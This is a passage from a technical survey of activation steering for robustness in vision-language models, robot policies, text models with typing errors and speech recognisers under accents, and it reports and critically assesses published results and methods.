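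H varied irregularly with the number of directions. For Qwen3-VL-8B on rotated medical images, it was 65.4 with two directions, 64.7 with four, 70.7 with eight, 63.7 with 16 and 69.6 with 32. Eight was best in four of six settings, but Gemma-3-12B did better with two on smudged robot scenes, scoring 77.1 against 73.6 with eight. Jumps of six points up and down are hard to explain by what the added directions contain, and look more like the sensitivity to near ties. They are also a reason for caution about the main results, because Jung and colleagues used eight directions throughout and do not describe choosing this number on validation images.

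More calibration pairs did not always help. On smudged robot scenes, using all the pairs instead of 50 raised H from 67.0 to 73.6 in Gemma-3-12B and from 78.6 to 82.5 in Qwen3-VL-8B. On rotated medical images, Gemma-3-12B did better with 50 pairs than with all 192.

### Transfer to other corruptions and datasets

FlipDir is calibrated for one model, one dataset and one known corruption at a time. To test transfer, Jung and colleagues took subspaces from one dataset and corruption and used them on another, with the same model. They used the layer and strength they had selected for the new setting, so an operator would still need flipped examples from that setting.

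In twelve such tests between datasets, H was 0.1 to 6.8 points lower than with a subspace from the setting itself. In six of them, it was also lower than with the best competing method, which needs no subspace. The largest loss, 9.8 points, occurred within a single dataset. On rotated medical images, Qwen3-VL-8B had an H of 70.7 with a subspace from rotated medical images, but 60.9 with one from medical images with altered contrast. A subspace from blurred robot scenes gave 70.2, although both the dataset and the corruption were different.

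Gemma-3-12B's results on science questions with exposure shifts hardly depended on which corruption the steering subspace came from. Four subspaces borrowed from other corruptions gave an H between 61.1 and 61.6, and the matching one gave 61.6. This could mean that different corruptions cause flips along the same directions. A simpler explanation could also be that steering works there mainly by disturbing close choices between words, in which case the precise directions matter little.

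### When steering restores more answers than it changes

H gives recovery the same weight however rare flips are, but an operator would want to know the total number of changed answers. Let p be the share of altered images on which the answer flips. Without steering, the model keeps its original answer on 1 − p of them. With steering, it does so on (1 − p)N + pF. Steering therefore comes out ahead only if

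p > (1 − N) / (1 − N + F)

For Qwen3-VL-8B on blurred robot scenes, N is 0.930 and F is 0.670, so steering every blurred image would help overall only if more than 9.5% of them flipped the answer. The search found a flip for 16.8% of the questions, but only after trying many variants of each, so the share of individual blurred images that flip the answer is probably well below 9.5%. If so, steering them all would change more answers than it restored. The threshold for Gemma-3-12B on science questions with exposure shifts is 38%. Any clean images among the inputs raise the threshold, because steering can only lose answers on those.

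A changed answer is not necessarily worse. Gemma-3-12B answered fewer than half of the science questions correctly on the original images, so many of the answers that count as preserved or recovered are wrong. Restoring the original answer might still improve accuracy, since the two open models were right on only about 30% of the flipped images. But questions whose answers flip are likely to be ones the model already found difficult. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were right much more often on questions whose answers stayed the same across all variants. Jung and colleagues do not report accuracy with steering, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

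## Robot policies facing camera noise and displacement

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images, joint positions and an instruction into movements. It runs repeatedly during a task, because each movement changes the next camera image. A small error can put the gripper in a position that rarely occurred in training, which makes another error more likely. Researchers therefore usually score a policy by the share of runs in which the robot completes its task.

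*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering can raise this share when the camera is noisy or out of place, or when the gripper starts in an unusual position. It compares a fixed vector with a feedback controller that adjusts the correction at every layer.

### World action models

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which build on a vision-language model and output movements directly. World action models start from a video generator instead and, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), learn to predict future observations as well as actions.

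Hong and colleagues worked mainly with Cosmos-Policy, a video model with two billion parameters that researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford trained further on robot demonstrations. The model represents its inputs and outputs as frames of a video (*Cosmos Policy*, 2026). The first frames contain the current joint positions and camera images. The later frames contain the next series of movements, the joint positions and images that should result, and an estimate of how well the run will go. These later frames begin as random noise, which the model removes over several passes. The robot then carries out the series of movements, called an action chunk, and the model starts again with new images.

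The tests used LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated multi-step tasks, such as putting two objects in a basket. Without a disturbance, Cosmos-Policy succeeded in 97.6% of runs.

### Pairs for noise, camera and gripper

Hong and colleagues ran the model on the same camera images with and without Gaussian noise. For a moved camera, they paired the usual view of a scene with a view from the new position. They recorded the activations of all 28 layers in each of five denoising passes.

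Displacing the gripper changes which movement is correct, so it is not strictly a corruption. The model also often succeeded from a displaced start, so a vector pointing away from all such runs would have steered it away from good behaviour too. For this disturbance, Hong and colleagues therefore compared successful runs with failed ones, all with a displaced gripper.

### A separability test in three dimensions

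Before steering, they tested whether each disturbance moves the activations in a consistent way:

1. Average each activation over its tokens, which leaves one vector per input.
2. Take the differences between paired vectors and find the three directions along which these differences vary most.
3. Project all the vectors, clean and disturbed, onto these three directions.
4. Fit a plane between the two groups with a linear support vector machine, and compute the hinge loss:

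loss = mean of max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

Here x is a projected activation, w and b define the plane, and y is 1 for a clean input and −1 for a disturbed one. A point well on the correct side adds nothing to the loss, a point on the plane adds 1, and a point on the wrong side adds more than 1. The loss is 0 for perfect separation and about 1 for guessing. Reducing the activations to three dimensions is necessary because in thousands of dimensions, a plane can separate almost any few hundred points, however they are labelled.

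The world action models Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT showed clear separation for several disturbances. LingBot-VA, which predicts video first and then derives actions from it, showed little or none. Vision-language-action models differ in a similar way. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, features relevant to actions were hard to separate linearly in OpenVLA but easy to separate in π0.5.

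Steering may not work even when separation is good, as with noise in SigLIP. Averaging over tokens also makes a shared shift look larger than it is in any single token, as it did in vision-language models.

### Adding the average difference

The simpler of the two steering methods adds the average clean-minus-disturbed difference a, multiplied by a strength γ:

h′ = h + γa

Since a is the corruption direction v with its sign reversed, this is ordinary subtraction with α = γ. Each layer and denoising pass has its own vector, which stays the same throughout the run.

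The best strength under noise was γ = 0.1, which adds a tenth of the displacement at each layer. These additions accumulate in the residual stream. If all 28 layers had the same displacement and left earlier additions unchanged, the total by the last layer would be 2.8 times the displacement. Neither condition holds exactly in a real model, but the accumulation probably explains why such a small γ was enough.

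### Feedback steering with WA-LQR

The feedback method is called World-Action Linear Quadratic Regulator (WA-LQR). A linear quadratic regulator is a standard control engineering tool that balances the remaining error against the effort of correcting it. Using one here requires knowing how a change at one layer affects the next, and for whole activations that information is too large to store. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (Hong, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a video model whose activation has about 88 million entries. A matrix relating two such layers would take up more than 30 petabytes.

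WA-LQR therefore applies SVD to the paired differences and keeps 64 directions. Within this subspace, it measures how far the activation extends along the average clean-minus-disturbed direction and compares the result with a target. The gap δₗ is the current activation minus the target at layer l, and uₗ is the correction added there. The controller chooses the corrections that

minimise Σ (δₗᵀQₗδₗ + uₗᵀRuₗ) + δ_LᵀQ_Lδ_L, where δₗ₊₁ = Aₗδₗ + Bₗuₗ

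The sum runs over the layers from 0 to L − 1. Its first term penalises the gap at each layer, with a weight Qₗ. The term with R penalises large corrections, and the one after the sum penalises the gap that remains at the end. Aₗ describes how a gap before a layer turns into a gap after it, and Bₗ describes how the correction changes that gap. The solution is a correction proportional to the gap,

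uₗ = −Kₗδₗ

where the gain Kₗ can be computed in advance.

For example, suppose one layer remains, the gap is a single number, 4, and both penalties have equal weight. If the layer passes the gap on unchanged, the best correction is −2, which leaves a gap of 2. If the layer would halve the gap by itself, the best correction is −1. If there is no gap, the best correction is 0. A fixed vector would add the same amount in all three cases.

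The method relies on layers behaving almost linearly for small changes, which *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* had found in language models. In Cosmos-Policy, the linear prediction closely matched the true activation in direction and length. The matrices Aₗ were also similar across inputs, so a controller computed on one task could be used on another.

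The weight R grows exponentially from one action chunk to the next, so steering is strongest at the start of a run and then fades, which could limit the feedback. This suits gripper displacement, which matters most at the start, better than camera noise, which lasts the whole run.

The other choice is the target, which the formula sets to a multiple of the average difference's length, measured from zero. Activations also contain a component common to all inputs, so a clean activation may not lie at this target, and the controller might correct clean inputs too. An appendix instead describes the gap as measured from a nominal run, which would avoid the problem if that run was clean.

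### Results on Cosmos-Policy

Each figure in the table covers five tasks with 30 runs each, and the margins are one standard error.

| Disturbance | No steering | Plain addition | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 26.7% ± 3.6 | 67.3% ± 3.8 | 58.7% ± 4.0 |
| Moved camera | 46.0% ± 4.1 | 49.3% ± 4.1 | 59.3% ± 4.0 |
| Displaced gripper | 61.3% ± 4.0 | 63.3% ± 3.9 | 72.7% ± 3.6 |

Measured against the 97.6% success rate on all ten undisturbed tasks, plain addition recovered about 57% of the loss in success rate under noise, and WA-LQR recovered about 45%. Plain addition recovered 6% of the loss for both the moved camera and the gripper, while WA-LQR recovered 26% and 31%, respectively. The improvement under noise is far too large to be due to chance. WA-LQR's gains on the other two disturbances are a little more than twice their standard errors, so they are probably real but could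 be much smaller than measured.

Hong and colleagues suggest that plain addition did better under noise because noise is so clearly separable. It may also have done better because WA-LQR's corrections fade. Plain addition's poor result with the moved camera is easier to understand. Moving a camera shifts each object in the image by an amount that depends on its distance, so the change in a given token depends on the scene.

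They also tried splitting the instruction into subtasks, which did not help with the moved camera or the gripper and reduced success under noise to 0.7%. They report no test with random vectors. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) includes such a control for a navigation model that wrote out its reasoning only a quarter as often after a change of camera. Adding an average activation vector made the model write out its reasoning more often, while adding random vectors did not. The experiment did not measure whether the model reached its destination.

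*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Cosmos-Policy without steering on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of disturbed LIBERO tasks. The policy succeeded in 92.7% of runs with image noise, 75.8% with a moved camera and 63.3% with a different starting position for the robot. The images it predicted even showed the moving arm without the noise. Steering helped most with noise, which the model already handles well at ordinary levels, so the noise in the steering experiment must have been severe.

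### Strength and undisturbed runs

Plain addition is very sensitive to γ. Using the noise vectors from task 6, Hong and colleagues measured average success on the same five tasks at different strengths:

| γ | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 26.6% | 36.2% | 50.8% | 52.6% | 67.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |

The robot failed every run at a steering strength of γ = 0.2, twice the best value. At 0.15, success was 13% on task 6 but still 80% on task 4. The results at γ = 0.1 match those in the main comparison, so the strength appears to have been chosen using the test tasks, which makes the 67.3% somewhat optimistic. At the neighbouring value of 0.075, plain addition would have done worse than WA-LQR.

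This sensitivity is Hong and colleagues' main argument for feedback. But WA-LQR has its own settings for the target, the penalties and the speed of fading. Hong and colleagues searched for good values and give no comparable table of how success depends on them.

They also report no steered runs without a disturbance, so we don't know how much, if at all, either method reduces performance under normal conditions. This matters more for a robot than for an image classifier, because a robot's camera may be clear for most of the day and a wrong movement can break something.

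### Transfer between tasks

A disturbance moved the activations in different directions on different tasks, so Hong and colleagues pooled the activations of two tasks at a time and repeated the separability test. If one plane still separated clean from disturbed activations, they treated the two tasks as sharing a direction. This gave a group of five tasks for each disturbance. They estimated the vectors and matrices on one task in each group and used them on all five.

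Under noise, vectors taken from task 6 helped the other four tasks about as much as they helped task 6 itself. Plain addition raised success from 36.7% to 76.7% on task 6 and from an average of about 24% to 65% on the others. With WA-LQR and a moved camera, success rose by 27 points on task 6 and by an average of 10 points on the others, ranging from 3 points on tasks 4 and 9 to 27 on task 5. With 30 runs per task, differences of this size could partly be chance.

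These averages apply to tasks selected because they seemed to share a direction. An operator would have to repeat the analysis for a new task, since Hong and colleagues know of no way to predict which tasks belong together. They did not test a noise vector on a moved camera, and the results on blood cells give little reason to expect one to work there.

### Other architectures

The same methods gave different results in the other two models. DiT4DiT was run 30 times on each of four gripper tasks and three noise tasks, and LingBot-VA was run 20 times on each of five tasks under each disturbance.

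| Model and disturbance | No steering | Plain addition | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT4DiT, noise | 15.6% ± 3.8 | 43.3% ± 5.2 | 48.9% ± 5.3 |
| DiT4DiT, gripper | 65.7% ± 4.3 | 65.8% ± 4.3 | 71.7% ± 4.1 |
| LingBot-VA, noise | 59.0% ± 4.9 | 38.0% ± 4.9 | 56.0% ± 5.0 |
| LingBot-VA, camera | 48.0% ± 5.0 | 41.0% ± 4.9 | 51.0% ± 5.0 |
| LingBot-VA, gripper | 72.0% ± 4.5 | 72.0% ± 4.5 | 75.0% ± 4.3 |

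As the separability test predicted, both methods greatly improved DiT4DiT under noise, while neither clearly improved LingBot-VA under any disturbance. Applying WA-LQR to LingBot-VA's video module instead of its action module gave the same averages. Across tasks and models, steering helped more when the hinge loss was lower.

The evidence that the test works as a predictor is still limited. It covers only three models, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between LingBot-VA and the other two. LingBot-VA also had less room to improve under noise, since it already succeeded in 59% of runs. Because LingBot-VA showed no task groups of its own, Hong and colleagues used the groups from Cosmos-Policy, which may not suit it.

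LingBot-VA's drop from 59.0% to 38.0% also suggests that the steering strength, γ, was poorly chosen. A small enough γ leaves any model almost unchanged, so a search on the same tasks would have found a value that did little harm. WA-LQR avoided the drop, but that may be because the controller did very little.

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used steering to try to make OpenVLA move the robot arm higher or faster. Strong fixed steering reduced average success from 71.4% to 27.4% for height and 1.8% for speed. A feedback controller that adjusted the steering strength to the remaining error kept success at 71.0% and 72.5%, respectively. But the arm's average speed over the four task sets was 14.2 cm/s without steering and 14.3 cm/s with the controller, against a target of 30 cm/s. The robot seems to have kept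 succeeding largely because steering hardly changed its speed.

### Correcting the view of a moved camera

When the camera has moved, correcting the image may work better than correcting activations. *Homeward* (2026) describes a method that estimates the camera's new position and the depth of the scene, then redraws the image as it would look from the camera position used in training. The method fills gaps in the redrawn image from one clean reference image and draws the robot's arm from its measured joint positions.

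To see how much this approach could achieve, the researchers first used exact depth and camera positions from the simulator. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, rose from 79.7% to 90.4% on ten LIBERO tasks, and from 35.5% to 82.9% for the largest camera shifts. Estimated depth is less accurate, and the model and tasks differ from those of Hong and colleagues, but the 47-point gain for the largest shifts is still several times WA-LQR's 13 points. Redrawing the view uses the geometry of the scene, which a fixed direction in activation space cannot represent.

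### COAST: from failed towards successful runs

WA-LQR and plain addition need examples of the particular disturbance, whereas *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* needs only runs labelled as successes or failures, whatever caused the failures. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 runs per task for COAST and recorded activations in the part of the policy that produces the movements.

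They then built a conceptor for the successful runs and another for the failed ones. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps directions along which activations vary a lot and shrinks the others. If the variance along a direction is s, the conceptor multiplies the activation's component there by

s / (s + 1/κ²)

where the aperture κ sets how much variance a direction needs to pass. A further formula combines the two conceptors into a matrix C that favours directions prominent in successes but not in failures. The policy's activation at one layer becomes

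h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh

with a strength β that was usually 0.1 or 0.3.

Suppose a direction has a weight of 0.9 in the success conceptor and 0.2 in the failure conceptor. Its combined weight is 0.73, so with β = 0.3 the activation keeps 92% of its component in that direction. If the weight is 0.9 in both conceptors, the combined weight is 0.10 and the activation keeps 73%. *COAST* therefore changes the relative sizes of the activation's components without adding anything to it.

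The table compares it with adding the average difference between successes and failures. The *COAST* figures are for a version that uses one matrix for all denoising steps.

| Policy and benchmark | No steering | Average vector | *COAST* |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43% | 47% | 76% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 36% | 45% |

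Miao and colleagues used seven of RoboCasa's simulated kitchen tasks. On a real robot, *COAST* raised π0.5's success rate by about 40 percentage points on average over three tasks with 15 runs each.

The large gain on LIBERO-10 was measured on a version of π0.5 from early in its training. Miao and colleagues used this version because the fully trained model succeeds in 92.4% of runs there and would have supplied too few failures. Steering raised the early version's success rate to 76%, or 80% with a separate matrix for each denoising step, which is still below the fully trained model's rate. The paper describes 30 test runs per task, but all the LIBERO-10 success rates for π0.5 with and without *COAST* are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per task and therefore more uncertainty. The RoboCasa results for GR00T and Diffusion Policy are more informative about finished policies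 because both were fully trained.

Miao and colleagues also found that *COAST* helped more on tasks where the subspaces of successful and failed runs overlapped more, with a rank correlation of 0.59. This is compatible with the separability test because the two measures describe different properties of the activations. Hinge loss depends on whether two groups of activations lie in different places, whereas a conceptor is computed after subtracting each group's average and describes only the directions in which the group spreads out. Two groups can therefore spread out in the same directions and still lie far apart.

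A conceptor from one task tended to help more on another when the two tasks' failure subspaces overlapped more, with correlations of 0.30 on LIBERO-10 and 0.49 on RoboCasa, but overlap between success subspaces made no clear difference. These correlations are too weak to be a reliable guide for choosing a source task. The sizes of the transfer gains are also doubtful. The table lists an 80-point gain for one LIBERO-10 task, but that task's unsteered success rate in the main results was 60%, so it could have gained at most 40 points. Either the transfer test used a different baseline or the table contains an error.

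Miao and colleagues did not test added noise or a deliberately moved camera. RoboCasa varies the lighting, textures and layout between runs, so some failures there may come from unfamiliar images, but others probably come from difficult grasps or object positions. *COAST* works without distinguishing between these causes, but it requires failed runs from the place where the robot will work, and collecting them on a real robot means letting it make mistakes there.

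## Typing errors in text and unfamiliar accents in speech

Hong and colleagues corrected every layer of a robot policy, whereas *COAST* changed only one. An engineer who steers at a single layer has to choose which one. Experiments on typing errors give reason to doubt the obvious choice, which is the layer where the corruption moves the activations most or where activation patching restores the answer. Studies of speech recognition also show that the best layer can depend on how the steering vector was made.

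### Three measurements per layer

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, gave five language models grade-school maths problems with six kinds of surface error: typing errors, characters misread by a scanner, wrong spacing, wrong capitals, speech-like misspellings and homophones. They measured three things in each model:

1. Sensitivity is how far the errors move a layer's activations. It equals one minus the cosine between the average activations for the clean and the corrupted text.
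2. Causality is the share of lost answers that activation patching at that layer restores.
3. Repairability is the change in accuracy on corrupted problems after training a small adapter in about five neighbouring layers. The adapter (of a type called LoRA) adds a trained correction to the layers' weights.

In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the errors caused a large displacement of the activations in the early layers, but between 21% and 60% of it had disappeared by the last layer. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the displacement grew with depth.

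To check the patching method, Labiosa and colleagues also restored the clean activations in all layers at once, which should bring back nearly every answer. Only Phi-3.5 (100%) and Llama-3 (90%) passed the 80% threshold. In these two models, sensitivity and causality had strong negative correlations across layers (−0.88 and −0.72). Patching worked best in roughly the first eight layers.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so a model's 32 layers provide only three to five independent observations. Depth alone might also produce a negative correlation. The models write out their solutions, and each new word draws on the problem's activations at every layer. A patch at layer 3 leaves only the first few layers corrupted, while a patch at layer 30 leaves almost all of them corrupted, so recovery should fall with depth for any kind of error. Sensitivity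 rises with depth in Llama-3, so depth could explain its negative correlation. Depth explains Phi-3.5's correlation less well, because displacement in that model starts high and then shrinks. Displacement and recovery should therefore fall together, unless the early peak is confined to the first layer or two.

### Where adapters did harm

The table gives the change in accuracy on corrupted problems, in percentage points, for the three models with usable results.

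| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not tested |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Labiosa and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that adapters do the most harm at the layers the diagnostics flag. In Phi-3.5, adapters in the layers where patching worked best lowered the score by 0.9 and 1.4 points, far less than those in the middle layers. In Llama-3, adapters in layers 5–9 did the most harm in the main test, but when the researchers trained new adapters, those in layers 10–14 lowered the score by 12.2 points. Qwen2.5-7B had failed the patching check, and adapters did the most harm in layers that two statistics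 of its weights had marked as the best. The results support a simpler rule, that adapters did the most damage in the middle layers and the least in the last ones.

The proposed mechanism is "cascade disruption". Patching inserts the exact clean activation, but an adapter learns an approximate correction and applies it to every input, including clean ones. Every later layer receives the altered activations, so an early adapter disturbs more of the network than a late one. Labiosa and colleagues checked this by comparing the adapted and original models on clean problems. The activations were identical before the adapter and differed from that point through the last layer. The total disturbance was largest for the earliest adapters.

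Accuracy tended to be lower when disturbance was greater in all four models measured, with rank correlations between −0.43 and −0.66. But each correlation is based on only six adapter positions, and none is statistically significant. The very first layers were also not the worst place for an adapter, although the mechanism implies they should be.

Another possible cause is that adapters in the middle layers interfere with repairs the model already makes. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes neurons in Gemma 2 that respond to typing errors. More of these neurons were active in the early-middle layers when the model handled an error correctly than when it failed.

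Most of the adapters lowered accuracy on corrupted problems despite being trained on them. The experiment therefore shows where a poor adapter does least damage, and a good one might work best in a different position. The results also depended on training settings. Mistral lost between 4 and 19 points wherever the adapter was placed, but one adapter retrained at a fifth of the learning rate gained 0.1 points. On multiple-choice questions, which need only a short answer, the clearest loss was 1.8 points. This fits the idea that small disturbances add up over a long written solution.

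### A gain that came from cutting answers short

A repair that Labiosa and colleagues first believed was successful lowered accuracy when the model was allowed longer answers. They trained adapters in layers 15–19 of Phi-3.5 with an extra penalty for moving activations away from the original model's. In the first test, accuracy on corrupted problems rose by 7.3 points, but the test stopped each answer after 100 tokens and scored unfinished solutions as empty, which favoured any change that made the model write less. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapters lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. For one adapter in Qwen2.5-7B, a gain of 11.6 points became a loss of 7.5.

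The same error could easily occur in tests of steering, because steering can change the length of a model's output. VTI, for example, shortened a vision-language model's descriptions by 19%. A comparison of steered and unsteered models on written-out reasoning needs an output limit high enough for both to finish.

### From adapters to steering vectors

All the repairs in these experiments were trained adapters, so we can only infer how steering vectors would behave. An ungated steering vector would also disturb every later layer on clean text, but it always adds the same shift, whereas an adapter's correction varies with the activation.

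Results from audio generation show that the choice of layer can affect activation steering and weight changes differently. In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026), activation steering worked better when restricted to the layers found by activation patching. The same restriction worsened a method that changes weights, reducing one measure of its performance by 21% to 25%. In CLIP, correcting connections into early layers removed much of a written word's influence with little downside.

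Researchers first noticed the mismatch between diagnosis and repair when editing model weights. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) edited single facts in the language model GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and knowing where patching had located the fact explained only another 0.1%.

Other diagnostics may do better for steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applies a model's final readout to each layer's activations to measure how well the relevant concept can already be read there. Across 24 concept families and five models, this measure predicted the best steering layers with rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.92. In two small models, steering at the recommended layer changed the text as intended, while steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect.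 Billa's vectors introduce concepts rather than remove corruptions, so the method would need a separate test on typing errors.

### How language models cope by themselves

A language model can often answer correctly despite errors in its input, without any steering. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then gave them sequences in which some numbers were wrong. The models often continued these sequences correctly. Five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters likewise answered many questions despite missing, replaced or misspelled words.

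Garg and Beck call this context restoration, but the term may be too strong. A sequence of 40 or more numbers repeats its rule many times, so a model could rely on the intact numbers without reconstructing the corrupted ones.

In activation patching experiments, the positions that most affected the answer changed with depth. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, restoring the activation at a corrupted number affected the answer about 20 times as much as patching the activation at an intact one. A few layers later, the intact numbers had more effect, and near the last layer almost all of the effect was at the position where the model predicts the next number. The order was the same in the pretrained models. Steering at the misspelled words would therefore have to happen in the early layers. In later layers, steering would have to be applied to the rest of the text or the final token, where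 the error's effects have already spread.

Steering may also have unpredictable effects on the answers that need it. Garg and Beck moved the final token's activation in steps from its clean value to its corrupted one. When the model handled the corruption, the right answer's score changed roughly in proportion to the distance. When the model failed, the score deviated much more from a straight line, about four times as much at the full distance. In those cases, subtracting half of the displacement could restore far more or far less than half of the lost score, which makes it harder to choose one steering strength for all inputs.

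A linear probe on the first layer's activation predicted whether a pretrained model would fail, with an average AUC of 0.78. Flagging the 10% of inputs that the probe rated most likely to fail caught between 16% and 33% of the failures, and between 58% and 77% of the flagged inputs did fail. Such a probe could be used to decide when to apply steering. But the test combined light and heavy corruption, so part of the probe's success may come from detecting how badly a text is corrupted.

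### Accents and text-matched pairs

An accent, like a corruption, changes the sound without changing the correct transcript. But it shifts the input rather than damaging it. A Scottish speaker's recording has no clean original and needs no restoring. In these studies, "standard" speech mostly means speech that the recogniser handles better.

In *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2-Audio, a speech-language model, with a direction for each accent. They estimated each direction from 1,000 pairs of recordings. In each pair, a speaker with the accent and a standard speaker read the same sentence, so the direction should not reflect the words. The researchers averaged each recording's activations over time, calculated the mean difference between the two groups, and added it to the activations at every moment of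 new recordings. They tried this at each of the 32 layers in the model's audio encoder, at four strengths, using speakers and sentences that were not in the original pairs.

The table gives word error rates, which are the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The last column is for a small set of trained weights.

| Accent | No steering | Steering | Trained weights |
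|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish | 26.7% | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| South African | 29.9% | 4.4% | 27.1% |
| Canadian | 37.3% | 3.5% | 32.6% |
| Northern Irish | 36.3% | 6.6% | 31.6% |
| Irish | 31.9% | 6.4% | 30.3% |
| Arabic | 18.1% | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| Hindi | 14.3% | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Spanish | 15.3% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Training worked better for the last three accents, which had about 800 training examples each, and steering worked better for the others, which had fewer than 200.

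These are among the largest improvements from a fixed vector in the cases so far, but the test favoured steering. Sun and colleagues chose half of the test recordings from those that the unsteered model had got wrong. They also appear to have chosen the layer and strength on the same recordings. For the Canadian speakers, an overall error rate of 37% implies about 75% in the half with errors, which seems far too high for an accent alone. The model may sometimes have produced something other than a transcript, and almost any disturbance might have corrected that. Sun and colleagues report no control with a random vector of equal length, which would have tested this.

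### Speaker groups without matched texts

Recordings of different people saying the same sentences are rare outside research collections, so Herron, Colagrande and colleagues (2026), in *How to Get the Best and Fairest Performance*, estimated directions from whatever the speakers said. They averaged the activations for each speaker, then for each group, and took the difference between the averages for a standard group and another group. They grouped speakers by age, gender, dialect or native language, or by the sound of their voices.

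Herron and colleagues tested three recognisers (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper) on smart-speaker commands from 1,038 people and on sentences read by 24 non-native speakers. They tried four steering strengths at each layer and reported the best combination for each model and way of grouping, so the results are an upper limit on the benefit. Even so, steering barely helped. Averaged over speakers, it never reduced the character error rate, which counts letters instead of words, by more than 0.07 percentage points. The starting rates on the commands were 7.8%, 5.8% and 3.9%.

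They attribute the failure to the lack of matched texts. But matching only ensures that differences in wording cancel, and these should largely cancel over many recordings anyway. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) also found small effects in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, using recordings in which every speaker reads the same English passage. Steering HuBERT from Spanish-accented towards native English speech lowered the word error rate from 12.0% to 11.3%, compared with 3.3% for native speakers. This was the largest reduction in the 22 settings they selected for a closer test, and it rests on only 36 recordings. The way Sun and colleagues chose their test recordings may explain more of the difference than text matching does.

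Vectors trained on transcribed speech did much better than subtraction. Herron and colleagues left the recognisers' weights frozen and adjusted one vector per layer to reduce transcription errors. The best vectors were trained on groups of similar-sounding speakers and lowered the character error rates on the commands to 5.4%, 3.5% and 2.7%. A single set of vectors for all speakers achieved 73% to 85% of this improvement, so most of it came from adapting to the collection as a whole, perhaps including its short commands and transcription style. The comparison with subtraction is also uneven, since the trained vectors acted on all layers and the subtracted ones on a single layer.

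### The best layer in a speech encoder

In speech models also, the layers that score highest on a diagnostic measure are not always the best ones to steer. Before steering, Sun and colleagues measured how far a shift at each layer moved the encoder's output from accented towards standard speech, beyond the effect of a change of speaker. This measure was highest from layer 21 onwards, but steering worked best in layers 15–19. It was unstable in later layers and caused massive errors at the last layer.

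Bourrel and colleagues compared the benefit of steering at each layer with the accuracy of a linear probe that recognises the speaker's group. For gender in Whisper, the two were unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.004. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, so a probe can sometimes narrow the search for a layer to steer. In wav2vec 2.0, steering with one vector made the next layer's probe label 99.9% of male speakers' recordings as female, up from 8%. The word error rate rose slightly, from 36.8% to 36.9%.

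The best layer to steer evidently depends on the vector and the task as well as on the network, since vectors trained for the same type of encoder worked best at different layers. In *SALSA*, Yegorova, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) trained vectors on transcripts of children's speech and of conversations that mix Mandarin and English. In Qwen2-Audio, steering the later encoder layers worked best, and steering the language model helped much less. The researchers restored each activation's original length after adding the vector, which may have prevented the breakdown that Sun and colleagues saw in the last layer. With 2,000 training examples, the word error rate fell from 28.6% to 15.8% on one collection of children's speech but rose from 30.5% to 38.7% on another.

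### The cost for other speakers

None of these studies shows how an accent vector affects speakers without the accent. Sun and colleagues tested only accented speech. Bourrel and colleagues steered only recordings from the group with more errors, using labels that a recogniser in normal use would not have. Herron and colleagues report that their trained vectors helped poorly recognised speakers most and did not harm the others. But except when they used vectors trained on a whole collection, they steered each speaker with vectors trained on that speaker's or group's own speech, so the test doesn't show what happens when a system misjudges an accent.

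Bourrel and colleagues point out that asking for or guessing a speaker's background would raise privacy and fairness problems. They also warn against treating the group with fewer errors as the standard for how everyone should sound. Herron and colleagues group by voice instead, which avoids background labels but still requires transcribed speech for training.

### Invented words for non-speech sound

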